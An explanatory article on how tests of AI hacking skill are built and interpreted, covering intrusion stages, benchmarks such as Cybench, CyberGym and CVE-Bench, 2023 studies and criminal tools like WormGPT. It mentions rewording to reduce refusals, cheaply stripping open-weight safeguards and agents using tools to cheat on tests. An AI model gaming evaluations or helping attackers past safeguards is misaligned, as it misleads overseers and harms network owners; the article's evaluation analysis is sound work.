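# How tests of AI hacking skill are interpreted, and what changed from 2023

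## What a cyber attack involves and what a test can show

Tests of AI hacking skill measure how well an AI model can do the work of breaking into computer systems. Most of the models tested are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and they take in and produce text, including computer code and commands. AI companies run such tests before they release a model, university groups publish sets of test tasks, and some governments have their own testers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has evaluated leading models since November of that year, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

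Companies deciding whether to release a model, and governments considering restricting one, use the scores to judge what criminals or spies could do with it. The same skills also serve defence. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, and many organisations pay penetration testers to attack their networks and report how they got in. A high score is therefore evidence of ability but, on its own, rather weak evidence of what will happen to any real network.

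### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend, such as a web form that lets a stranger read other customers' records. Official definitions are broader. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, also counts weak security procedures and internal controls. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Common cyber attacks* (2016), includes features that work as intended but that an attacker can misuse, and user errors such as choosing a guessable password. The narrow definition suits a discussion of tests because testers can copy faulty software exactly, but not an employee who might be tricked. Phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, is hard to simulate reliably,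 as Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues note in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*.

An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks, and a person or a model may be able to do only one of them.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists yet. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits such a flaw. In 2016 NCSC put the market price of zero-days at up to hundreds of thousands of pounds. The price reflects how quickly they lose value. Once a flaw becomes public, people write reusable tools for it, sometimes within days, and from then on it endangers only the many organisations that have not installed the fix. Attackers of every skill level tend to try freely available tools first, and Missotten and colleagues cite industry reports in which intruders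 often get in through known vulnerabilities, stolen passwords and phishing. So a model can be useful to an attacker without finding zero-days, a skill that many intrusions don't require.

### The stages of an intrusion

An imaginary company has thirty employees. Anyone on the internet can reach its web server, which takes orders. The internal network behind that server consists of Windows office computers, a file server with contracts and payroll records, and a backup machine. An intruder would attack the company in five stages.

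- Finding targets: the intruder learns that the web server exists and what software it runs, perhaps from a sweep of the internet that turned up thousands like it.
- First access: the intruder gets a foothold, through a vulnerability in the server or with an employee's stolen password.
- Gaining privileges: the intruder exchanges an account with few rights for one with an administrator's rights.
- Moving between machines: the intruder gets from the web server to the office computers and the file server.
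- Taking data or causing damage: the intruder copies the payroll records, or makes the company's files unreadable and demands a ransom.

Specialists divide the sequence in different ways. NCSC has four stages, and the Cyber Kill Chain of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin has seven. The finest division in common use is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit organisation MITRE. It has 15 "tactics", which are goals an intruder may have at some point in an attack. Papers from before the spring of 2026 list 14, because MITRE had not yet split the tactic of evading defences into hiding and disabling security tools (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). Neither of these has a fixed place in the sequence. The intruder in the example company has to stay unnoticed throughout, and may repeat some stages, for example after taking over an office computer and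 finding nothing on it.

Outsiders tend to forget the middle stages of an attack. According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), intruders can often enter and explore a network with ordinary access rights, but need higher ones to carry out what they came for. Control of the example company's web server might yield only a list of orders, while the payroll is two machines away. Missotten and colleagues argue that most of an attacker's work comes after first access. They cite a figure of about 80 per cent of working time spent moving between machines, but it comes from a security vendor's 2016 white paper that is no longer online, and it deserves little weight. They also cite a better documented but less direct figure, that the median intruder in 2024 spent 11 days inside a network before anyone noticed, though part of that time may have been idle. Their general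 point is still plausible, but the exact proportion is unknown.

### Models, agents and safeguards

A language model by itself cannot attack anything. Someone could describe the example company's web server to it and get back an explanation or some code, but they would have to run the code, check the result and ask the next question themselves.

An agent is a model that does this in a loop without the person. The software around the model, called its scaffold, passes the model's commands to tools such as a command line or a web browser and returns the output as text. The model reads it and writes the next command. A scaffold may also keep notes for the model or break a long job into smaller ones. Each turn uses tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and testers set a token budget that limits how many a model may use in one attempt. When AISI compared two scaffolds for the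 same model, it allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It had first spent two weeks improving the newer scaffold on separate practice tasks. Testers call this work elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. A score therefore reflects the model, its scaffold, the token budget and the human preparation, although headlines usually attribute it to the model alone.

Safeguards are the refusals and filters that stop a released model from helping with attacks. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, run other programs that watch the conversation and block dangerous output, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. Testers often switch these safeguards off because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. The resulting score describes what an attacker could get from the model without safeguards. A model that runs only on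 its developer's servers usually has them, and how well they work must be tested separately. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, offers much less protection, because the user can remove the trained refusals cheaply and leave out the filters.

### Three claims that people confuse

Readers can take the news that a model did well in a hacking test as any of three claims:

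- the model solves a test task;
- the model could carry out an attack on a defended real organisation;
- the model changes how much harm attackers do.

Only the claim about the task follows fairly directly from the score, and it still needs checking. Suppose testers build a copy of the example company's web server, plant a vulnerability in it, and an agent gets in. One success may be luck, so they repeat the attempt; AISI normally gives each model ten tries at a task. They also need to read the record of what the agent did, because agents can use their tools to cheat, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, has found. If the task comes from a public hacking competition, the model may have seen a solution in training, because players post their solutions online, as Ghanem (2025) remarks in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about his work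 at the institute. CAISI issued a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for comment by March 2026, on the grounds that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

Showing that an agent could attack a real organisation takes evidence on several things that a test task leaves out. A test task is built to have a solution, whereas a company's real server may be up to date and offer no way in. The agent must also get through every stage of the attack. If it had an 80 per cent chance at each of the five stages, and the chances were independent, it would get through all five about 33 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of five). Real chances are not independent, and an agent may try again after a failure, which raises the figure. But a failed attempt on a real network can also set off an alarm, which lowers it. A defended organisation has monitoring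 software, and perhaps staff who react, which the test task lacks. Ghanem says the ability to avoid a monitoring system is probably the first thing he would check.

"Defended" can also describe anything from a hardened target, meaning a system with strong, current security controls and no deliberately planted flaw, to a firm that never changed its default passwords. A claim that a model can attack "real organisations" means little without a description of their defences.

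Supporting the claim about harm requires measuring uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the tools available without it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind distinguish capability uplift, where more people become able to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. They argue that the main danger is cheaper attacks. Some stages of a complex attack used to take months of expert work, which only well-funded groups could afford. On this argument, the thirty-person company has been safe from skilled intruders partly because attacking it was not worth their time. A model that greatly reduced the time needed would change that, even if it had no skill that a human expert lacks.

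A model's real-world impact also depends on people and institutions. NCSC's paper stresses that an attacker needs a motive and an opportunity as well as the ability, and the company can reduce the opportunity. The impact also depends on who can get hold of the model, whether the safeguards hold, and whether defenders use the same model to find and fix the flaws sooner. No test of the model alone can establish these facts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines its subject to exclude real-world impact evaluations, and AISI cautions that its own evaluations do not capture every factor behind real-world impact.

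The three claims are separate, and a model can do harm without being able to attack a whole organisation. For example, a model that could never get from the web server to the payroll might still write thousands of convincing fraudulent emails for people who can. A model might also manage an entire intrusion but add little harm, if the only people with access to it already had tools as good.

### Which evidence covers which part of an attack

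Five kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and for the example company each covers a different portion of the trouble.

Isolated tasks test one skill on one target. The usual form is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained hacking exercise solved by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Grading is easy because a program only has to compare strings. In the example, the task is a copy of the web server with a flaw in it. It covers first access, or perhaps the step to administrator's rights, but leaves out the office network. Ghanem describes typical CTF tasks as having a handful of Linux machines at most, all visible to one another, with few false trails and rarely any monitoring. Missotten and colleagues sorted the tasks in six published test sets by ATT&CK tactic. Two of the sets had no task on moving between machines, and in the other four such tasks made up between 6 and 11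 per cent. Even those shares slightly overstate how well the sets test this skill, because one of the four has roughly one machine per scenario, which leaves almost nowhere to move.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which a whole attack must be carried out. They add the office computers, the file server and the barriers between them, and they cover the later stages of an attack best. AISI's ranges, as Ghanem described them in February 2025, assumed that the intruder had gained first access, so a test would start with the company's web server already compromised. They also did not simulate employees whom an intruder might deceive.

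Tests on real software use the same program the company runs, as its maker ships it. Nobody has planted flaws in it, so any flaw found is a real one, possibly a zero-day. The results are good evidence about the flaws available to attackers. They don't show whether this particular company has the affected version, whether its settings expose the flaw, or what an intruder could do next. Some testers answer part of this by also testing live systems, with the owner's permission.

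Some studies test human attackers who use AI, rather than a model working alone. Researchers could give two groups of novices the same replica of the company's network, let only one group use a model, and compare how far each gets. The difference directly measures uplift if the volunteers resemble the attackers of concern. Trials of fraudulent emails are also studies of this kind, and they are the only experiments that test the company's staff.

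Rodriguez and colleagues also list quizzes on security knowledge and forecasts of a model's effect on attacks. Both can help testers choose what to examine, but neither involves breaking into anything.

Reported incidents are the only evidence that can cover all five stages at a real company with an intruder who means harm, but they are also the least controlled. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* counts only the breaches and attacks that organisations identified and were willing to report, so the true extent may be greater. Even so, 43 per cent of businesses reported at least one in the preceding 12 months. A break-in at the example company would therefore not be unusual, and would not by itself suggest that AI was involved. The company's logs may show which machines the intruder touched but not whether a person or a model composed the commands. An AI provider's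 records can show what somebody asked a model to do, but not necessarily whether any victim was harmed. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, drew on over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, including requests for research on known vulnerabilities and for help with malicious scripts. An investigator who wants to establish how much of an intrusion a model carried out needs both the company's logs and the provider's records, but the provider will have no records if the intruder ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

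## What was measured and what was reported in 2023

### Expectations before the tests

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks published with GPT-4 in March 2023, was the best-informed public view of AI hacking skill at the time. Outside security experts who tried the model told OpenAI that it could explain some vulnerabilities, if the source code was short enough for it to take in at once, but did poorly at building exploits for them. It helped with drafting phishing emails and reading through logs. OpenAI judged it no better than existing tools for finding targets, exploiting vulnerabilities and navigating a network. Overall, the company said GPT-4 was "not vastly superior" to earlier models in this field, but continued a trend towards making some steps of an attack cheaper.

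These were expert opinions without a success rate, so later testers could not compare the next model against them. Some users were more impressed. *Capturing the Flag with GPT-4* (Lee, 2023) describes taking the model to a hacking contest in San Francisco, where it solved some challenges outright and wrote tedious scripts for others. Both accounts can be true, since a contest puzzle is a much smaller task than an intrusion.

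In March 2023 the European police agency Europol warned that ChatGPT could help criminals write convincing phishing messages and help people with little technical knowledge produce malicious code. In July Sami Khoury, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, told the news agency Reuters that attackers were already using AI for phishing, malicious code and disinformation. He gave no details that would show how much AI had helped the attackers.

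### The first measurements

Happe and Cito (2023), at the Vienna University of Technology, were among the first researchers to connect a model to a machine and let it attack. For *Getting pwn'd by AI*, they wrote a short program that repeatedly asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, for a command, ran the command on a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine and fed back the output. The model started with an ordinary user's account and had to get an administrator's. In an attack on the thirty-employee company, this would be the stage between first access and the intruder's move to another machine.

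Happe and Cito report that the program "routinely" took full control of the machine, but they give no success rate. They ran it some tens of times, and the runs differed in the commands the model chose and the weaknesses it found. The machine was also easy to attack, and one weakness that the model often used is so outdated that they joke about it in a footnote. When an attack needed several linked steps, the model sometimes requested the right information but didn't use it. It rarely refused to help, and small changes of wording made refusals even rarer.

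The two researchers also asked an agent to plan a test of a real company, with the company's consent. The plan was realistic, and the agent collected the names and email addresses of possible phishing targets from the company's website. It declined to scan the network or send any messages.

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covered more of an attack, but a human expert carried out the actions the model proposed. The expert followed each proposal exactly, even when it was plainly wrong, and reported the result to the model. The test used 13 practice machines from two training websites for penetration testers, and divided their known solutions into 182 steps so that a model could get credit for partial progress. GPT-4 broke into 4 of the 7 easy machines, 1 of the 4 medium ones and neither of the 2 hard ones, completing 95 of the 182 steps. GPT-3.5 broke into one machine and Google's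 Bard into two, all of them easy. The most common cause of failure was that the model lost track of what it had already found.

PentestGPT was a scaffold designed to fix this. It kept a written tree of finished and open tasks, and used separate sessions of the model to choose the next task and to work out the commands for it. With this scaffold, GPT-4 broke into 6 easy machines and 2 medium ones. When the researchers removed the part that kept the tree, GPT-4 did worse with the rest of the scaffold than with no scaffold.

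Deng and colleagues also tried the tool on ten machines that were then live on one of the training sites. Their introduction says it solved 4, but their detailed results show 5, with 17 of 50 attempts succeeding. The machines it solved were popular ones, each already solved by at least 4,395 people. Of the five it failed, four had been solved by fewer than 2,300 people each. They also tested the tool on a student hacking contest. They give its score as 1,500 points in one place and 1,400 in another, and the challenges they list as solved add up to 1,400. They say this would have placed it 24th of 248 teams, but the tool had five tries at every challenge, after the contest was over.

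It is hard to say how much of the success was due to the human. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) cites a demonstration in which PentestGPT's lead author worked out without the tool's help that a firewall was causing a failure. He had the expertise to recognize the problem, but a novice might have stopped there.

The first widely used test set without such a helper was InterCode-CTF. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) announced it in June with a single worked example. Results followed later that year in *Language Agents as Hackers*, by the same group and one more author. They took 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and gave GPT-4 ten turns at each. They cited Khoury's warning among their reasons for wanting a measurement.

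GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks, including 20 of the 33 in the "general skills" category. It solved 7 of 27 tasks on working out what a compiled program does, 4 of 19 on cryptography, and none of the 4 on exploiting flaws in compiled programs. It solved both tasks on websites, but there were only two because the test environment had no browser. Every success came in the first four of its ten turns. Later turns didn't help because GPT-4 tended to repeat its commands with small adjustments where a person would have tried something else. It used all ten turns in about 30 seconds, while the researchers had needed an average of three and a half minutes per task. They also tried GPT-3.5 and two open-weight models, but could not get them to issue usable commands consistently.

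Meta's *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) put 1,000 requests for help with cyber attacks to seven models, with 100 requests for each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK. Another model judged whether each answer would be useful to an attacker. On average, the models complied with 53 per cent of the requests. Nobody tested whether the answers worked, so the result mainly measures willingness to help. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such sets of requests, treats these ones as a test of compliance.

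The 53 per cent figure is hard to interpret, even as a measure of willingness. Bhatt and colleagues write that they tested "openly malicious requests", but they built those requests from sentence fragments that include openings such as "As a security tester" and pleas for a "benign" example. Penetration testers do ask for such things, and a model that answers them is not obviously misbehaving. The more useful finding may be that models better at coding complied more often, which meant that developers could not count on more skilled models to refuse more often.

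AISI published its 2023 figures only later. It reported that 2023's models had a success rate of under 9 per cent on apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. Its figure for early 2024 is just over 10 per cent. The tasks are not public, so nobody can compare them directly with picoCTF's, but the low rate fits what the universities found on problems that needed more than a few steps.

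### The first reported uses

Criminals were experimenting before most of these researchers had published. In January 2023 the security company Check Point described hacking forum posts from December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, in which people showed off scripts they had made with it. Check Point called the tools basic. One script collected files from a computer and sent them elsewhere. Another encrypted files, and its author said it was the first script he had ever written.

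In July 2023, a seller on a criminal forum advertised a product called WormGPT as a chatbot like ChatGPT without the restrictions, and said it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. The security company SlashNext tested it by having it write one email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice. SlashNext found the email persuasive, but no real account manager received it. The seller closed the service in August, complaining about the publicity.

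FraudGPT went on sale the same month for 200 dollars a month. Its advertisement promised undetectable malware and help with finding vulnerabilities, and Netenrich, the security company that publicized it, was mostly describing that advertisement. Researchers at Trend Micro, another security company, looked into such products that summer and found promotional material for FraudGPT but no solid proof that it worked. Sellers on criminal forums also cheat their customers, so an advertisement is weak evidence even that a product exists. The two names still became shorthand for criminal AI.

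Microsoft and OpenAI's February 2024 disclosure is much better evidence, because OpenAI could see what people had typed. The companies named five groups that they linked to states, two to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI closed the groups' accounts. The groups had used OpenAI's models to translate technical papers, look up public information on organisations and known vulnerabilities, fix errors in code, write simple scripts and draft phishing messages. The Russian group had asked about satellite communications and radar.

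OpenAI assessed that its models gave such users only limited, incremental help beyond what they could get from public tools without AI. Microsoft said that it had not identified significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring. Neither company could see what the same groups did with open-weight models on their own machines. The uses they did see were office work. A search engine, a translator and a colleague could have provided nearly all of the same help, and none of it required the model to interact with a victim's network.

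### The dispute over 87 per cent

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that an agent using GPT-4 had exploited 87 per cent of a set of real vulnerabilities. A "one-day" vulnerability is one that is already public but that the owner of the system has not yet fixed, so the attacker can read about it, unlike a zero-day.

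The set held 15 flaws in open-source software, which the researchers reproduced on isolated machines. The agent was only 91 lines of code. It could browse web pages, search the web, run commands and write files, and for the main test it also had the published description of the flaw. Without that description, it did much worse.

| What the GPT-4 agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Exploit the flaw with the description, at least once in five tries | 13 of 15 (87%) |
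| Exploit the flaw with the description, average over single tries | 40% |
| Exploit the flaw without the description, at least once in five tries | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Identify the right flaw without the description, at least once in five tries | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The rise from 40 per cent success with one try to 87 per cent with five is roughly what retrying would produce. If every flaw had offered the same 40 per cent chance and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would have been about 92 per cent (1 − 0.6⁵). The 87 per cent figure matters if an attacker can retry unnoticed; otherwise the 40 per cent figure does.

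Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. Their own figures suggest something a little different. Without the description the agent still identified the right flaw in five cases, but it could exploit only one of the five. So the description did more than tell the agent where to look. It seems also to have supplied part of what the agent needed to carry out the attack, although five cases are too few to build much on. (A further figure, that the agent identified 55.6 per cent of the 11 newest flaws, cannot be right as stated, because no whole number out of 11 gives that share.)

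Within days, the security researcher Chris Rohlf rejected the paper's conclusions in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), pointing out that the data set was small and consisted mostly of familiar kinds of web flaw. Two months earlier, however, in a reply to the same group's paper on hacking websites, he had accepted that automation could lower costs for both attackers and defenders, and had asked for careful analysis of such claims.

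The agent may have looked up some of its solutions, because it could search the web and people often publish working exploits for known flaws. Fang and colleagues stress that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the agent exploited 9 of those 11. That timing rules out memorised solutions for the 11, but not solutions found online. The researchers also withheld their prompt for ethical reasons and offered it on request, so readers could not repeat the test from the public version alone.

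The experiment does not establish that GPT-4 could work out an exploit from a short description, as a skilled person does. A criminal, however, would hardly care whether the agent invented the exploit or found it on a website and got it working. He would care whether it was cheaper than the alternatives. The paper's estimate is 8.80 dollars per successful exploit, against 25 dollars for a human expert, but the human figure comes from an assumed half-hour at 50 dollars an hour, and no human took part in the experiment.

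The comparison with other software is even weaker. Two vulnerability scanners scored zero, but according to the paper itself, such scanners cannot carry out an exploit by themselves, and several of the flaws were of types they could not handle.

Some readers greatly overstated the result. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT can craft attacks based on chip vulnerabilities* turned the cost estimate into a claim that GPT-4 was "already better than humans" at exploitation. OECD's *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities* (2024), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, says the agent exploited zero-days, although every flaw in the set was already public. The Illinois group's next paper acknowledged that agents still did poorly on flaws unknown to them beforehand and proposed teams of agents as a remedy. The security writer Bruce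 Schneier reposted its abstract in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*.

The 87 per cent figure is now out of date as a description of what models can do. In 2026 Anthropic, another AI developer, reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits from 18 recent security fixes to the Firefox browser, a much harder target than most of the web software in the Illinois set.

### Whether 2023 was a turning point

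The case for a real jump in ability during 2023 rests on the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 broke into one practice machine, while GPT-4 broke into five. GPT-3.5 also could not keep to the format that InterCode-CTF required, and it exploited none of the Illinois group's 15 flaws. Fang and colleagues suggest that an ability may have emerged with GPT-4, though they say this needs more investigation. But GPT-3.5 had already taken over the machine in Vienna. It may have done worse in the other tests less because it lacked knowledge of hacking than because it could not reliably use tools in the way a particular scaffold required. Fang and colleagues also thought it was much worse at using tools.

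AISI's longer series appears to show a gradual rise rather than a sudden jump. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time, measured by how long an expert would need, rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI did not exist in early 2023, so it presumably obtained the first data points by testing older models later. Because the series starts in 2023, it cannot show whether progress was faster that year than in earlier years.

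The claim that AI hacking skill was first measured in 2023 needs a qualification, because researchers had trained special-purpose programs to play parts of capture-the-flag contests since at least 2021, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. In 2023, researchers began testing general-purpose language models, which anyone could rent, on tasks that others could run again with the next model. The 2023 date is also approximate for reported use, since the first forum scripts date from December 2022 and the best evidence on state-linked groups dates from February 2024.

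"Shift" is therefore a fair word for the change in what people could know about AI hacking, but too strong for the change in what attackers could do. Before 2023 people argued from forecasts, and by early 2024 they had measurements and a few observed users. In the tests where a model acted alone, it faced one machine or one puzzle, and in the reported cases a person did the attacking. *End-to-end hacking with language models* (2024), which describes an attempt to build a hacking agent on GPT-4, still concluded in April 2024 that competent ones were "not there yet". Public reports of intrusions in which AI agents did most of the work date from 2025 and 2026.

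## Isolated tasks, success rates and time horizons

Most published figures on AI hacking skill still come from isolated tasks, as they did in 2023. The tasks are harder now, but the models have improved faster, and the best models now solve every task in one well-known set. The meaning of a score depends on what the agent had to do and how many tries it had, and both vary a good deal between task sets.

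### One task from start to score

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes one CTF task, MOTP, from start to finish. The target is a small website whose login page asks for a username, a password and several one-time codes. The website runs on its own simulated machine, and the agent works from a second machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools.

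The agent gets a brief instruction to capture the flag at a certain address, along with a list of the website's source code files and a copy of them. The flag in the copy is a dummy and only the running website holds the real one, so the agent has to break in. To do this, it has to find two flaws and use them together. The source code contains a working username and password, and a mistake in the program that checks the one-time codes lets a visitor get past the check.

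On each turn, the model receives the instructions and a record of its last three turns. It writes a few lines of reflection and planning, then one command, which the scaffold runs and adds to the record with its output. The run ends when the agent submits an answer or after 15 turns. A program compares the submitted answer with the correct string. A match scores 1, even if the agent found the answer clumsily or by luck, and anything else scores 0.

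The first human team to solve MOTP needed 52 minutes. None of the eight models in the 2024 paper solved it from the instructions alone. In December of that year, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI was the predecessor of CAISI). Four of the five models they compared solved MOTP between one and six times in ten tries. But US AISI, which ran this part of the test, allowed 100 messages per try instead of the earlier paper's 15 turns and had fixed bugs in some tasks, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

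### Four sets of tasks

Cybench has 40 tasks like MOTP, taken from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. Its main novelty is that it measures difficulty from human results. Contest organisers usually assign points to a task in advance, by judgement, but Cybench uses the first solve time, which is the time that passed before the first team solved the task. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. An ordinary professional would probably need longer than the fastest of many teams. Even so, first solve time was a very good guide to which tasks models could solve in 2024. Without hints, 73 per cent of the tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes were solved by at least one model, and no model solved a task with a longer time.

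*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The vulnerabilities come from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs masses of random input to find crashes. The agent receives the source code from before the fix, typically over a thousand files, and a description of the flaw with a median length of 24 words. It must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs this input on the versions of the program from before and after the fix. The agent succeeds if only the earlier version crashes, which is good evidence that it found the flaw in the description.

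Wang and colleagues also vary how much help the agent gets. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5 per cent of the flaws without a description and about 9 per cent with one. At the next level of help, the agent also gets the place where the program crashed, and at the easiest level it gets the fix as well. That last level imitates an attacker who studies a newly published fix to attack people who haven't installed it.

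A crash shows that the flaw exists, but it doesn't give anybody control of the machine. Wang and colleagues list exploitation among the things a future version should test. Their set also covers only one family of flaws, errors in how C and C++ programs handle memory. An attacker may well break into the thirty-employee company's web server through a different kind of flaw.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) requires agents to carry out working attacks on web software. The researchers rebuilt 40 websites and web programs with critical-rated flaws that had appeared in the US government's vulnerability database in May and June 2024. Setting up and exploiting each one took them between 5 and 24 hours. The agent can aim for any of eight outcomes, such as making the site stop responding, reading a secret table in its database or logging in as its administrator. A grading program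 on the target machine checks whether one of these outcomes has happened.

CVE-Bench and CyberGym treat an agent that finds the wrong flaw in opposite ways. In one CVE-Bench task, which involved a payroll program, the agent ignored the flaw described in its instructions and used an easier one in the login form to get in as administrator, which counted as a success. In CyberGym, an input that triggers a different flaw usually crashes the repaired version too, so it counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues collected 759 such inputs, a few of which exposed previously unreported flaws. CVE-Bench's rule is closer to what an attacker cares about, while CyberGym's is better for comparing models on the same task.

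AISI's set, the narrow cyber suite, is mostly private. In the o1 test it had 47 tasks, 15 of them from a public student contest. By spring 2026 it had 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, and AISI had built the harder ones with two security companies, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Private tasks are much less likely to be in a model's training data, but outsiders can't check them or their labels.

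Those labels rest on expert judgement about how much experience a person would need, and their definitions have changed. An "apprentice" had one to three years of professional experience in the 2024 test, but apprentice-level tasks needed less than one year in AISI's later trends report. A tier can also contain few tasks. US AISI and UK AISI tested o1 on only 13 apprentice tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by nearly eight percentage points. They give that rate as 46 per cent in their summary and 36 per cent in their detailed results.

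### From launch scores to the latest ones

| Set | Best result in the first paper | Latest result found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 17.5% in one try; 20.0% in three tries with a different scaffold (both Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 100% on 35 of the 40 tasks (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| CyberGym | 17.9% (Claude Sonnet 4); 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks (GPT-5) | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026) |
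| CVE-Bench | 13% or 25%, in five tries (GPT-4o) | 90% on 34 of the 40 tasks (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026) |

The launch scores are out of date, although people still quote them. The 13 per cent for CVE-Bench was never very clear. In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues attribute it to agents that had a description of the flaw, but in their results they attribute it to agents without one and give 25 per cent for agents with one. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on self-improving hacking agents, lists an earlier result of 12.5 per cent (5 of 40) for the setting with a description.

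Even the higher CVE-Bench success rate is far below the 87 per cent that the same Illinois group had published a year earlier, although CVE-Bench used a newer model. Both results came from giving the agent a description of the flaw and five tries. The earlier flaws were presumably easier, and the earlier agent could search the web. Changing the test can therefore affect the reported success rate more than moving to a newer generation of models does.

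The latest figures mostly come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic itself ran Cybench on Mythos Preview, leaving out five tasks because of limits in its test infrastructure, and now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that Anthropic used its own scaffold and that nobody had independently verified the results. The CyberGym record is OpenAI's own claim, reported in Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. The 90 per cent score on CVE-Bench comes from the original version. A later audit found faults in that version's grading, so *CyberEvolver* uses a corrected one.

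The rise from about 20 to about 85 per cent on CyberGym reflects better models, but also scaffolds and budgets that differ from those in the first paper. These differences seem unlikely to explain most of the rise. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 83.1 per cent, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and the setup was probably similar for both. AISI, which has no models to sell, also found large gains. On its hardest tier, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error, while the slightly older GPT-5.4 solved 52.4 per cent. According to The Decoder, every leading model had been able to solve all the basic tasks since at least February 2026.

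Researchers have responded with longer tasks. In *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor with 920 vulnerabilities, the agent must find the flaw, demonstrate it and write the fix. In its September 2026 report on newer models, Anthropic highlights ExploitBench and ExploitGym, among other tests, but not Cybench.

### One try or ten

Testers report success in two ways. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k can't be lower than pass@1 and is often much higher.

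Take a single task on which each attempt succeeds with probability p. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt (p = 0.3), its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (k = 10) is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent.

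For a set of tasks, this formula has to be applied to each task separately and the results then averaged. Applying it to a model's average score gives badly wrong answers. In US AISI's test, o1 succeeded in 34.5 per cent of single attempts on Cybench. Putting that average into the formula gives a prediction that o1 would solve over 98 per cent of the tasks in ten tries, but it solved 45 per cent. It solved about a dozen tasks on every try and 22 on none, so repetition helped only with the handful in between. An average of 30 per cent can mean that every task has a 30 per cent chance, in which case the model would solve nearly all of them in ten tries, or that 30 per cent of the tasks are certain and the rest hopeless, in which case ten tries change nothing.

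Ten failures in a row are weaker evidence that a model cannot solve a task than they look, though. A model with a 26 per cent chance of success per attempt would still fail all ten about one time in twenty. "Never solved" in a table of ten tries therefore means the chance is probably below about a quarter.

Readers also need to check whether a score counts success on a single attempt or within several. The website AI World describes Claude Opus 4.6's score of about 100 per cent on Cybench as success within 30 tries, whereas Anthropic later listed the same model at 100 per cent for single attempts. The difference is small for a model that good, but it was more than ten points for o1.

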